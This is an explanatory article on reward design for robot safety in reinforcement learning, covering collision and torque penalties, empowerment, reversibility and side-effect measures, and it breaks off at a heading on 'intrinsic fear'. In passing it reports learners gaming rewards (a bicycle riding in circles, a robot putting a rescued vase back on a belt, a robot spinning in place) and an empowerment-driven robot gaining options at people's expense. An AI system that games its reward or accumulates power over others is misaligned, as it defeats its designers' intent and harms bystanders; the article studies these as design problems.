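# Intrinsic and auxiliary rewards for safe, durable robots in new environments

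## What intrinsic rewards are and what damages a robot

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or other system improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and find their way through buildings. An intrinsic reward here means an extra reward that the robot works out from its own sensors and body, on top of the reward for doing its job. Some researchers propose such rewards to keep robots from breaking themselves, or the things around them, in places their designers never saw.

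### Reinforcement learning with a delivery robot

Suppose a wheeled robot must carry a parcel from one end of an office building to the other. It reads its sensors and sends a command to its motors ten times a second. The *state* is everything about the robot and the building that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, speed and battery charge, and the person about to step out of a doorway. The robot's sensors detect only part of the state. An *action* is one motor command. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to an action. The *reward function* is a formula that assigns a number, the reward, to each step.

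*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (2023), a study of a robot moving among pedestrians, uses a typical reward function. The robot gains 200 points for reaching its goal and loses 200 for a collision. It gains 1 point for each step that brings it nearer the goal and 1 for each step that turns it towards the goal. It also loses 2 points on every step, which keeps it from lingering near the goal to collect the small bonuses.

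The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards on a trip, with later ones counting for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, 200 points earned 40 steps later count as about 134 points now.

Suppose the delivery robot has the pedestrian robot's figures without the small bonuses, and a discount factor of 1 for simplicity. It can take a narrow passage, which takes 40 steps and ends with the robot hitting the door frame on one trip in twenty, or a wide corridor, which takes 60 steps and never leads to a collision. The passage earns on average −80 + 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 200 = 100 points, and the corridor earns −120 + 200 = 80. Even if the learning works correctly, the best policy under this reward therefore takes the passage and hits the door frame on average once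 every twenty trips. The collision penalty would have to exceed 600 points for the corridor to earn more. Engineers usually find such figures by proposing a reward, training a policy, watching it and revising the reward. Researchers jokingly call this loop "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

### Task, auxiliary and intrinsic reward

The 200 points for arrival and the 2 points lost per step make up the *task reward*, which encourages the robot to do the job promptly. The collision penalty is an *auxiliary reward*, meaning any term an engineer adds to the task reward, whatever its source. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, which is to train on *R* + *F*, where *R* is the task reward and *F* the addition, and to judge the result on *R* alone.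 Additions can backfire. In a well-known example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner on a bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward over and over. One kind of addition, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Safety terms, however, are meant to change the best policy, so neither this guarantee nor judging on *R* alone suits them well. The owner of a delivery robot may want it to switch to the wide corridor even though it then scores lower on *R*.

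The word *intrinsic* comes from psychology, and researchers disagree about what it should mean for a machine. Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing something for its "inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence" (quoted in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023), which gives an engineer little to compute. In *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, Baldassarre (2019) accepts the older phrase "for its own sake" as a guide to intuition but defines motivations by their function. Extrinsic motivations serve an animal's material needs or a robot user's goals, while intrinsic motivations serve to gather knowledge and skills that become useful later. His standard extrinsic example is hunger, which fades when the animal eats and returns when blood sugar drops. A reward for a charged battery or a cool motor behaves like hunger,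 so by his definition it looks extrinsic.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ by degree. They reject a division based on whether a signal arises inside or outside the robot's casing, because all reward signals arise inside the agent. Even the reward from food depends on how full the eater is. They base the distinction instead on which reward functions make a learner fit across many environments, the idea behind the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues. Both kinds of reward contribute to fitness, but eating affects an animal's survival more directly than play does. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) restates the same continuum.

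Other authors define intrinsic rewards by what goes into the calculation. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if the agent computes it only from what it observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) defines an extrinsic reward as a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates rewards that relate directly to the task objective from rewards detached from it. By contrast, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, use the term for a reward based on task success. Their reward measures how closely the camera image at the end of an attempt resembles images of successful attempts, and they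 call it intrinsic because the robot's own vision network makes the comparison.

Here, an intrinsic reward is an auxiliary reward that the robot computes from its own observations, body or model of the world and that does not depend on the task's outcome. This definition adds independence from the task to Belikov's condition. It excludes the image score of Schaffer and colleagues, which is a task reward with an unusual name, and includes the battery and temperature terms that Baldassarre's test would exclude.

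Three common terms show where the definition bites.

A *torque penalty* subtracts points according to the turning force in each joint, often the square of that force. A robot can estimate the force from the current its motors draw, and the estimate doesn't depend on whether the parcel arrives. This makes the penalty intrinsic, although it would count as extrinsic under the 2022 survey's test because its formula never changes.

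A *collision penalty* is intrinsic if the robot's own sensors detect the collision, for example through a bumper or a jump in motor current. It is only auxiliary if it relies on contact forces from a simulator. The physics engine registers every contact and its force, which a real robot often cannot do. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trains humanoid robots to fall with less damage, points out that force measurements are readily available in simulation but missing on its robot, which has only motion sensors and joint encoders.

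A *curiosity bonus* rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar places or, in Schmidhuber's version from the early 1990s, for getting better at predicting what it will sense. It is intrinsic under nearly every definition but is not a safety term. It can still be useful when a robot is trained to be cautious. *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) describes an indoor robot whose reward combined a collision penalty with a bonus for exploring. Without the bonus, the robot learned to avoid collisions by spinning in place. But curiosity can also cause problems. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* recounts an experiment in which a curious agent's learning slowed drastically when researchers gave it a television whose channel it could change.

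### How robots break, and what they break

Sudden damage comes from falls and collisions. Meng and colleagues work with full-scale humanoids, which weigh 30 to 80 kilograms, and warn that one uncontrolled fall can destroy sensors, ruin actuators (the motors and gears that drive the joints) and leave the robot unusable. The location of an impact matters as much as its force, and their reward weights contact at the head and hands at 1,000, at the shins and shoulders at 1, and at the torso, thighs and elbows at 0.5. The damaging forces last only an instant, so during most of a fall the learning algorithm gets no signal about which movements would help.

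Slow damage builds up over minutes or years rather than in a single event. Overheating is the quickest form. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) measured it on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any of its twelve joint motors reaches about 86 °C. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot walked for about two hours at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room, then shut down with charge still in the battery. A learned policy trained without accounting for heat lasted 19 minutes with 5 kilograms on the robot's back. A reward for avoiding shutdown would teach such a robot very little, because at ten decisions a second, a shutdown 19 minutes ahead is 11,400 steps away, and a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks its weight to about 10⁻⁵⁰.

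Impact and fatigue damage a robot even more slowly. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot for learning experiments and found that repeated impacts wore down its foot tips and accumulated stress cracked its leg housings. Engineers often estimate fatigue with the Palmgren–Miner rule. If a part survives *N* cycles at a given load, each cycle at that load uses up 1/*N* of its life, and the part is expected to fail when the fractions add up to 1. Wear is also a safety concern wherever a robot has to handle things gently.

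A robot can finish a task undamaged and still harm people or its surroundings. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) counts people, animals and property alongside the robot itself, and notes that this is consistent with ISO 13482, the international standard for personal-care robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated policy for scratching a patient's itch that earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. An explicit penalty can help a great deal. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulator that tracks damage to objects, a robot trained with a penalty for such damage placed a plate safely over 80% of the time, against almost 0% in the comparison run. That penalty is auxiliary, not intrinsic,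 because it comes from the simulator's knowledge of the plate.

Damage during learning needs separate treatment because a robot that learns by trial and error makes mistakes before it learns to avoid them. Learning algorithms commonly begin with random actions. Lupu and colleagues cut this opening phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly because random movements could damage the robot, and a leg still broke during one learning run. They had it repaired within ten minutes, but that was largely because the parts were 3D-printed, and other robots may take longer to fix. Mistakes do more damage on larger machines. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a mobile robot that swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning in place, and on another occasion overloaded its wrist by lifting a bucket from a squat. A separate robot arm drove its elbow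 into a camera. Training in simulation avoids this damage, but the simulator may be wrong about the friction, heat and flexing that break real machines.

### Hazards nobody wrote down

An engineer can write a penalty for a known hazard, but not for one they haven't foreseen. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only grass and dirt, but the robot meets lava. Its terrain detector returns a meaningless classification, the reward function turns that into an arbitrary number, and the robot drives in. Testing in an environment without lava could not have revealed the problem, because a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer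 wanted, and plans cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

The researchers covered in the following sections hypothesize that a signal tied to the robot's own body, or to its control over what happens next, will carry over to new environments better than a list of named hazards. A delivery robot, for example, has the same motors in every building, and they heat up by the same physics. On a sticky patch of floor or a steep ramp, the motors draw extra current even if no designer listed the hazard. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) make a similar argument for a reward based on how much space a robot can still reach without crashing. The robot needs a model of its own motion and some way to sense whether a given movement would end in a collision, but it doesn't need a map of the building. Their tests were in simulation.

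There are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm touches nothing it shouldn't, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. That pull might barely register in the arm's motors, so a signal from the robot's body could miss the accident, just as a collision check does. If so, the hypothesis is stronger for harm to the robot than for harm to anything else.

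It also matters whether the reward function must carry over to the new building or only the policy. If the robot keeps learning there, it must still be able to compute the reward, which it can do if the reward uses only its own sensors. If training ends before deployment, as when a policy is learned in simulation and copied to the robot, only the policy carries over, and experiments are needed to check whether it still behaves safely.

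When a body signal seems to make a robot last longer, part of the gain may come from caution alone. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (2026) reports simulations of two machines in which the experimenters calculated wear by the Palmgren–Miner rule. A care robot that used motor signals to estimate the wear from its loads raised its certified service life from 51.5 to 323.3 months, with a gain in all 500 simulated lifetimes. For a rover, caution without any such signal accounted for 181.2 of 195.8 months, and the signal added the other 14.6. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore has to compare the body-based reward with both a hand-written penalty and a robot that simply drives more slowly.

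## Rewarding a robot for keeping its options open

When the delivery robot leaves the wide corridor for the narrow passage, it can no longer turn round or swerve past a pedestrian, and can only go forwards or back. Researchers have designed two reward signals that reflect this loss of options, neither of which requires a list of hazards. *Empowerment* measures how many different outcomes a robot can reliably bring about from its current state. *Reversibility* measures whether the robot can return to the state it was in before an action.

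### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for animals and machines. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it. Empowerment quantifies this preference for being prepared.

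The definition treats the robot's dealings with the world as a communication channel. A sequence of actions goes in, and a later sensor reading comes out. The *mutual information* between the two measures, in bits, how much the reading reveals about which actions the robot took. Empowerment in a state *x* is the *channel capacity*, the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

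*E*(*x*) = max [*H*(*S* | *x*) − *H*(*S* | *A*, *x*)]

*A* is the action sequence, *S* is the later reading, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the robot's actions can lead to many different readings. The second is large when the same actions lead to unpredictable readings. A robot sliding on ice may end up in many places, but it has little control over which one, so its empowerment is low. Empowerment measures what the robot could do, so the robot doesn't have to carry out any of these actions.

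If every action has one certain outcome and the states are countable, the second term is zero. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In the standard illustration, an agent in a 10 × 10 maze can step in four directions or stay put. On open ground it could reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.9 bits. Inside the maze, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells), depending on how much the walls restrict the agent's movement.

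The result depends heavily on the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny locked room can score as high as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the maze agent can reach every cell from every other, so all positions score the same and the measure gives no guidance. Longer horizons also require much more computation, since five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and about 95 trillion over twenty.

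The choice of sensors matters as much. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle. An immovable box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks the agent's way. A box that the agent can push and sense raises empowerment nearby because the agent can also change where the box is. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the box doesn't affect empowerment.

### From a count of states to a volume of space

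Real robots move through continuous space, where the original definition fails. Suppose a model of the robot contains no noise, so that each motor command leads to exactly one position. Any two commands, however similar, then lead to distinguishable positions. A robot that could stop at any exact point along a one-metre line could encode unlimited information in its choice of point. Its channel capacity is therefore infinite, whether it is in a cupboard or a hall. In the formula, the second entropy term becomes minus infinity, and subtracting it gives plus infinity.

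Daubt and Redder repair the definition in C-STEP, which stands for Continuous Space-Time Empowerment for Physics-informed safe reinforcement learning. They imagine adding a little random noise of size ε, the same everywhere. For small noise the capacity is then

*C*(*x*) = max *h*(*S* | *x*) − ln(ε√(2π*e*))

where *h* is the version of entropy for continuous quantities. As ε shrinks, the last term drives the total to infinity, but it has the same value in every state and so has no effect on which states score higher. They drop it and keep the first term. The entropy of a position within a region is highest when all points are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of the region's volume. This gives

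*E*(*x*) = log *V*(*x*)

where *V*(*x*) is the volume of states that the robot can reach within a time *T* along paths that hit nothing. A volume has simply replaced the maze's count of cells.

An exact volume is usually too hard to calculate, so the method estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw many random control sequences, each lasting *T* seconds, that start from the robot's current state.
2. Use the model of the robot's motion to work out the path that each sequence produces.
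3. Sort the end positions into those of collision-free paths and those of paths that hit something.
4. Estimate the total reachable region with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points. Group the end positions of the colliding paths into clusters and put a hull around each.
5. Subtract the volume of the collision hulls from the total and take the logarithm.

The drone experiments used 150 paths of 100 points each and a horizon of one second. The estimate measures only end positions, although the theory covers the whole state. Speed still affects the estimate because it determines where the paths end. A robot moving fast towards a wall has fewer collision-free paths than one standing still at the same spot, whereas a penalty based on distance alone would be the same for both.

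If *T* is too long, every sampled path hits something and the volume falls to zero. If it is too short, no path reaches an obstacle and the score doesn't reflect the danger. Daubt and Redder suggest setting *T* to the time the robot needs to stop from its top speed. A delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared would need 1.5 seconds and about 1.1 metres to stop. The horizon then includes the obstacles that the robot may be moving too fast to avoid by braking.

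### What the safety coefficient does

C-STEP multiplies the task reward by the logarithm, where most safety terms are added to it:

*r* = *r*_d × log(*c* × *V*)

Here *r*_d is a task reward between 0 and 1, and *c*, the *safety coefficient*, is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In the experiments *r*_d was *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the robot's distance to the target, so the reward rose towards 1 as the robot approached.

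Suppose the reachable volume is 2 in the delivery robot's narrow passage and 8 in the wide corridor. With natural logarithms, the multiplier log(*c* × *V*) takes these values:

| Safety coefficient *c* | Multiplier in the passage (*V* = 2) | Multiplier in the corridor (*V* = 8) | How much nearer the target the passage must be to earn as much per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.38 | 0.38 m |
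| 1 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 1.10 m |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 | no distance is enough |

A smaller *c* makes the robot more cautious by increasing the ratio of the larger multiplier to the smaller one, while the difference between them stays at 1.39 in every row. A large *c* adds a large constant to both multipliers, so the robot follows the task reward almost as if there were no safety term. At *c* = 0.5 the constant is zero, and a step in the passage earns nothing however close the target is.

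The logarithm is negative when the volume is below 1/*c*. At *c* = 0.5 and a volume of 1, the multiplier is −0.69, so the robot loses 0.03 per step three metres from the target and 0.42 per step half a metre away. The task reward now penalizes the robot for getting closer to the target. This is useful in a tight passage if another route exists, but harmful if the target itself is in a tight spot, such as a charging dock between two cabinets. Crashing could even become the better option. At a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.42 on every step adds up to a return of −42, whereas a collision ends the episode and stops the losses. An engineer would need to set a minimum value for the logarithm or choose *c* so that the volume in ordinary places stays above 1/*c*.

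Daubt and Redder propose that if the average reward after training is positive, the reachable volume exceeds *c* on average, which gives engineers a safety margin. By their formula, the threshold should be 1/*c*, which at *c* = 0.5 is 2 rather than 0.5. A robot with a positive average reward can still spend brief moments in very tight places.

### Tests of empowerment as a safety reward

In the first C-STEP test, a simulated ball had the same choice as the delivery robot, between a short, narrow path to its target and a longer, wide one. The ball took the wide path when trained with the C-STEP reward, but when trained on the task reward alone, it took the narrow path and collided more often.

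The second test used a simulated drone in a space 5 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. The drone sensed its velocity, its distance to the target and the readings of a laser scanner with 180 beams. The width and position of the obstacle changed in every episode, so the drone could not memorise a route. Daubt and Redder then flew each trained policy through 100 layouts:

| Reward | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
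|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| C-STEP, *c* = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| C-STEP, *c* = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| C-STEP, *c* = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The drone trained with *c* = 1 spent 73% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the drone trained on the task reward, and the one with *c* = 0.5 spent 86% less. Within half a metre, the reductions were only 3% and 19%. The reward taught the drones to avoid grazing the walls but did little to keep them farther away, which is consistent with its one-second horizon.

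The rise from 82% to 99% is large, but the steps between are less certain, since 89% and 92% differ by three layouts. The most cautious setting was also slightly faster than the middle one, which could be ordinary variation between training runs. All the layouts came from one family of obstacles in one simulator. The study included no significance tests and no comparison with another safety method, such as a collision penalty or a control barrier function, which keeps a robot inside a set of states known to be safe. The comparison drone's only penalty for crashing was the end of the episode, so the test can't separate the benefit of empowerment from the benefit of having any safety term.

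Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated empowerment without the ready-made motion model that C-STEP needs. Their neural networks learned from camera images to compress each situation and each action sequence into a short list of numbers, so that the outcome was approximately a matrix times the actions, plus noise. The capacity of such a channel has a known formula:

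*E* = max ½ Σ log(1 + σᵢ *p*ᵢ)

Each σᵢ measures how strongly one independent pattern of actions changes the outcome, and each *p*ᵢ is the share of a fixed total effort that goes to that pattern. Where walls block the robot, its actions change the outcome less, so the capacity falls.

They tested the estimate on a ball that could cross a wall through either of two tunnels, with the narrower one nearer the goal. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus β times empowerment. As they raised β, the ball switched to the wider tunnel and took longer to arrive. They showed sample paths but gave no collision counts. Touching a wall lost the ball some progress but did not damage it, so the experiment shows a change in preference more than a gain in safety. The same experiment also appears in an appendix to *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues,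 2020), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The main experiments in the 2020 paper are relevant to falls. A standing robot can do more than one lying on the floor, so rewarding empowerment alone should keep a robot upright. Zhao and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper on this reward, and it held its torso at standing height through a 200-step test, while a hopper acting at random fell over. On the simpler task of balancing a pendulum upright, their method of estimating empowerment succeeded consistently, while two earlier methods did not.

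There is little evidence from physical robots. In 2013, Salge and colleagues could cite only a proof of principle on Sony's robot dog AIBO. In *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Rifel (2025) proposes penalising moves into low-empowerment states and plans to test this on a pick-and-place task with no-go zones, but so far gives only expected results.

### Other people's options

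A robot that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to clear people out of its way, because people are obstacles too. van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the incentive and rewarded a robot for the empowerment of the people around it. Their robot draws a small map centred on each person, showing who is nearby and how fast they are moving. From these maps, neural networks estimate how much influence each person has over their own next position. The reward is

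*R* = 0.25 × (navigation reward) + 0.75 × (estimated human empowerment)

The navigation reward is 1 for reaching the goal, with penalties for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close.

The robot and one trained with SARL, a strong existing method, were compared in 500 simulated scenes with five walkers. Both reached their goals in 99% of the scenes and almost never collided. The walkers took 10.7 seconds on average to reach their own goals around the SARL robot and 9.1 seconds around the robot with the new reward. They also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them and had to do all the avoiding. The robot with the new reward took 10.9 seconds to reach its own goal, compared with 10.6 for the SARL robot, and moved more smoothly. It had learned to wait while others passed, whereas the SARL robot had learned that people would get out of its way.

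Thirty volunteers then each steered one walker in an interactive version of the simulator and rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The new reward received the highest scores. Neither test put people in a room with a physical robot. A standard avoidance algorithm controlled the simulated walkers, so they may have reacted more predictably than real pedestrians.

### Actions that a robot cannot undo

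Unlike empowerment, which concerns what a robot could do next, reversibility concerns whether it could return to an earlier state. Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007), in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, conjectured that most actions that damage a robot or its surroundings are irreversible. If so, a general rule against irreversible actions could replace separate rules about walls, stairs and doors.

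They tried the idea on a Khepera II, a real wheeled robot about 7 centimetres across with eight proximity sensors. The robot began with the assumption that driving backwards undoes driving forwards. This is always true if it counts only the turns of its wheels, but the proximity sensors reveal exceptions. Suppose the front sensor reads 15 units to an object, and the robot drives 10 forwards and 10 back. The sensor reads 15 again, so the action was reversible. If the object is only 8 units away, the robot pushes it 2 units before backing off, and the sensor then reads 10. The result is the same if the wheels slip or the motors stall. The robot thus learns that this move can't be undone, without having a concept of a collision. The method also works without information about where the sensors are on the body.

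In the experiment, the robot repeatedly made a random move, tried to reverse it, and then made another random move. Two programs learned from the same data. One recorded which moves the robot had managed to reverse, and the other was a basic reinforcement learner that lost 5 points whenever the motors stalled. The authors scored both on how well they predicted collisions. When the robot moved only forwards and backwards, both predicted correctly about 80% of the time within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, both needed about 2,000 steps to level off, and in a cramped triangular pen the reinforcement learner was slightly faster.

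The paper describes obstacle avoidance as emerging from the principle. But the robot moved at random throughout these runs, so the experiment measured only a forecast that the robot could have used to avoid obstacles. An earlier and simpler test by Eppendahl and Kruusmaa, with a robot moving back and forth between two walls, gives more direct evidence that suppressing irreversible moves leads to avoidance.

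The runs also revealed a serious weakness. The wheels occasionally caught on the uneven floor, and a stuck robot always ends up where it started, so every action it takes looks perfectly reversible.

Gavšin (2011), in *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, turned the idea into an intrinsic reward:

*r* = ε − *v*

Here *v* is the distance between the sensor readings before a move and those after the move and its reverse, and ε is the largest mismatch the engineer tolerates. With ε = 0.5, the move that returns to a reading of 15 earns 0.5, and the one that starts at 8 and ends at 10 earns −1.5. He compared this reward with an external one based on detected collisions, in simulations of the Khepera and a much larger robot, the Scitos G5. After 3,900 steps, both methods predicted collisions correctly 70% to 90% of the time. The intrinsic version was about 10% worse on the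 small robot and 5% worse on the large one. That is a small loss given that the engineer did not have to define a collision, though the thresholds still had to be chosen by hand. He also tested a real robot that started with experience from simulation. It was right 65% to 70% of the time at first and improved to about 80%.

Gavšin's most useful experiment was about harmless contact. A real Scitos G5 had to cover a floor of 80 cells, like a vacuum cleaner, with a movable round object in the way. Before pushing the object, the robot searched its model for a sequence of up to 14 actions that would take it round the object and push the object back. If it found none, for example because the object would end up in a corner, it didn't push. Gavšin compared this rule with two others over five runs each. A robot free to push anything covered the whole floor but left the object 1.5 to 1.9 metres from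 its starting place. A robot that avoided all contact left one to four cells uncovered and took at least 50% longer than the unrestricted robot. The robot with the reversibility rule covered every cell, returned the object almost to its original position and took only 3% to 10% longer than the unrestricted robot. The experiment used reversibility to decide whether a push was allowed, not as a reward, but it shows what the signal can add to a collision penalty, which would have treated every push alike.

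### Learning to recognise irreversible states

Trying every action and its reverse is impractical for a robot with many joints, so later methods estimate reversibility from data. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the ordinary reward:

*r*′ = *r* − λ(1 − Φ)

Φ is the learned estimate of how reversible an action is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method also includes a rollback, which returns the learner to the state it came from when an action turns out much worse than expected. This is possible in a simulator, but a physical robot can't always return to an earlier state, for example after dropping a glass.

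In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the robot can request help from a person, who resets the scene and marks where the recent experience became irreversible. Irreversible states by definition lead only to other irreversible states, so the person can find this point by binary search, checking the middle of the record and then the middle of the half that contains the change. A record of 1,000 steps needs about ten checks. The training reward in every irreversible state is *R*_min − ε, slightly less than the worst ordinary reward. The discounted total over an infinite future is (*R*_min − ε)/(1 − γ), which is less than any total the robot could get by staying in reversible states, so it learns to avoid irreversible ones.

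Other researchers avoid human labels by training a classifier to predict which of two observations came first. If the order is obvious, as with a whole glass and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that this method fails once an object has fallen out of reach and come to rest, because every observation then looks like the next and the classifier cannot distinguish this from harmless rest. The same problem had appeared almost twenty years earlier with the stuck Khepera.

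Their benchmark measures how learning robots fare as mistakes become harder to undo. A setting ρ between 0 and 1 controls this, for instance by determining how close to a table's edge a robot arm must place an object. To check whether a state is recoverable, a program saves the simulation, searches for a way back and restores the saved state. For an arm that learned without resets, the share of test runs in the table task that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95% as the target moved closer to the edge. An arm trained with a reset after each attempt had no such failures. Adding a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, did not change how often objects fell, but the arm could fetch them, and the share of irrecoverable runs fell to zero.

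The existing methods tested, including a rollback method and several designed for safe learning, all became trapped more often as ρ approached 1. A safety shield that steps in before an irreversible failure predicted such failures accurately, but it mostly succeeded only where the robot could still physically steer clear. A reversibility signal therefore has to arrive early enough for the robot to avoid the failure.

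### Penalties for side effects

The signals so far concern whether the robot can return, but its actions can also make other states unreachable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) presents a measure called relative reachability, which compares the states the robot can still reach with those it could have reached in a *baseline*, a reference world in which it behaved differently. In its simplest form, the penalty is the fraction of states that the robot's behaviour has cut off. If breaking a vase rules out 30 of 100 otherwise reachable states, the penalty is 0.3. A cruder measure checks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline state. In a test with a box, it could not distinguish irreversible moves that left the box recoverable from those that left it stuck.

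The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. Suppose a vase is travelling along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. If the baseline is a world where the robot never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Under some versions of the penalty, the robot rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. The paper calls this *offsetting*. A stepwise baseline is instead what would happen if the robot did nothing on the current step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no incentive to put it back. Every penalty that used this baseline performed well on the task.

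The paper also tested a measure based on *attainable utility*, the idea behind attainable utility preservation. An engineer picks a set of extra goals, and the penalty grows with any change in how well the robot could achieve them. The robot doesn't pursue these goals, which are used only to measure its abilities. Breaking a vase, for example, reduces its ability to achieve any goal that involves the vase. One version of the measure penalizes only losses of ability, and another penalizes gains as well.

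These tests used small grid worlds, where a program can list every state. A household robot can't list every state of a kitchen, so it would need a learned model of which differences matter, and that model could easily leave something out.

### Hard cases

Some useful acts are irreversible. The delivery robot can't take back a parcel it has handed over, and a vacuum cleaner can't put the dirt back. Gavšin concedes that a robot guided by reversibility alone would do nothing in most environments, since that is usually the safest choice. A simple penalty doesn't solve the problem either. If the delivery robot earns 200 points for arrival and loses 2 per step, as before, but also loses 150 for every irreversible act, it will deliver the parcel, but it will also break a vase if doing so saves more than 75 steps. Raising the penalty above 200 protects the vase but also stops the deliveries.

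Gavšin addresses this by letting the designer's rules decide wherever they apply and using reversibility as a backup elsewhere. This works when the designer knows in advance which irreversible acts the job needs. The order of actions can also matter. One task in Shaik and Venkataraman's benchmark is to pack a box and tape it shut. Taping is irreversible whether the box is full or empty, but only taping an empty box ruins the job. A penalty on irreversible acts is the same in both cases. A measure of attainable utility could distinguish them if one of its extra goals is a full box.

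A related difficulty, Salge and colleagues warn, is that an agent driven by empowerment won't seek out a goal in a place that offers few options. Lifts, charging docks and storage cupboards are all such places.

Harm that leaves the robot free to move is even harder to detect. The cord that pulls a glass pitcher off a table doesn't reduce the space that the arm can reach, so C-STEP would register nothing. It would also miss slow damage to the robot. The four-legged robot that overheated after 19 minutes could presumably move almost as freely in its last minute as in its first, and a one-second horizon shows no sign of the coming shutdown. A worn gear has no effect until it slips. Reversibility works better in principle, since a broken pitcher and a worn gear are both permanent. But the robot can detect changes only in what it senses, and the object in Gavšin's floor-covering test was represented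 only by its position. If the robot had scratched the object and pushed it back, the rule would have counted the action as undone.

The signals conflict when a robot can gain power over other people. A robot parked in the middle of a corridor junction keeps its own options open but blocks everyone else's. Salge and colleagues describe simulations in which one agent can raise its empowerment only by reducing another's. An attainable-utility penalty that counts gains as well as losses discourages this by penalizing new abilities, whereas an empowerment reward encourages the robot to acquire them. The reward for human empowerment addresses the blocked corridor directly, but it is based on people's freedom to move, regardless of what they want, so a robot that followed it strictly would open a stair gate for a toddler.

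## Penalising danger the robot predicts

A collision penalty applies only after a collision, and the learning algorithm must then work out which earlier actions led to it. Researchers have tried to make this easier by penalising the robot before the collision. Some train a neural network on past accidents to predict the next one. Others borrow from control theory and penalise the robot for moving too fast towards a limit that engineers already know, such as the furthest angle a knee can bend.

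### Intrinsic fear

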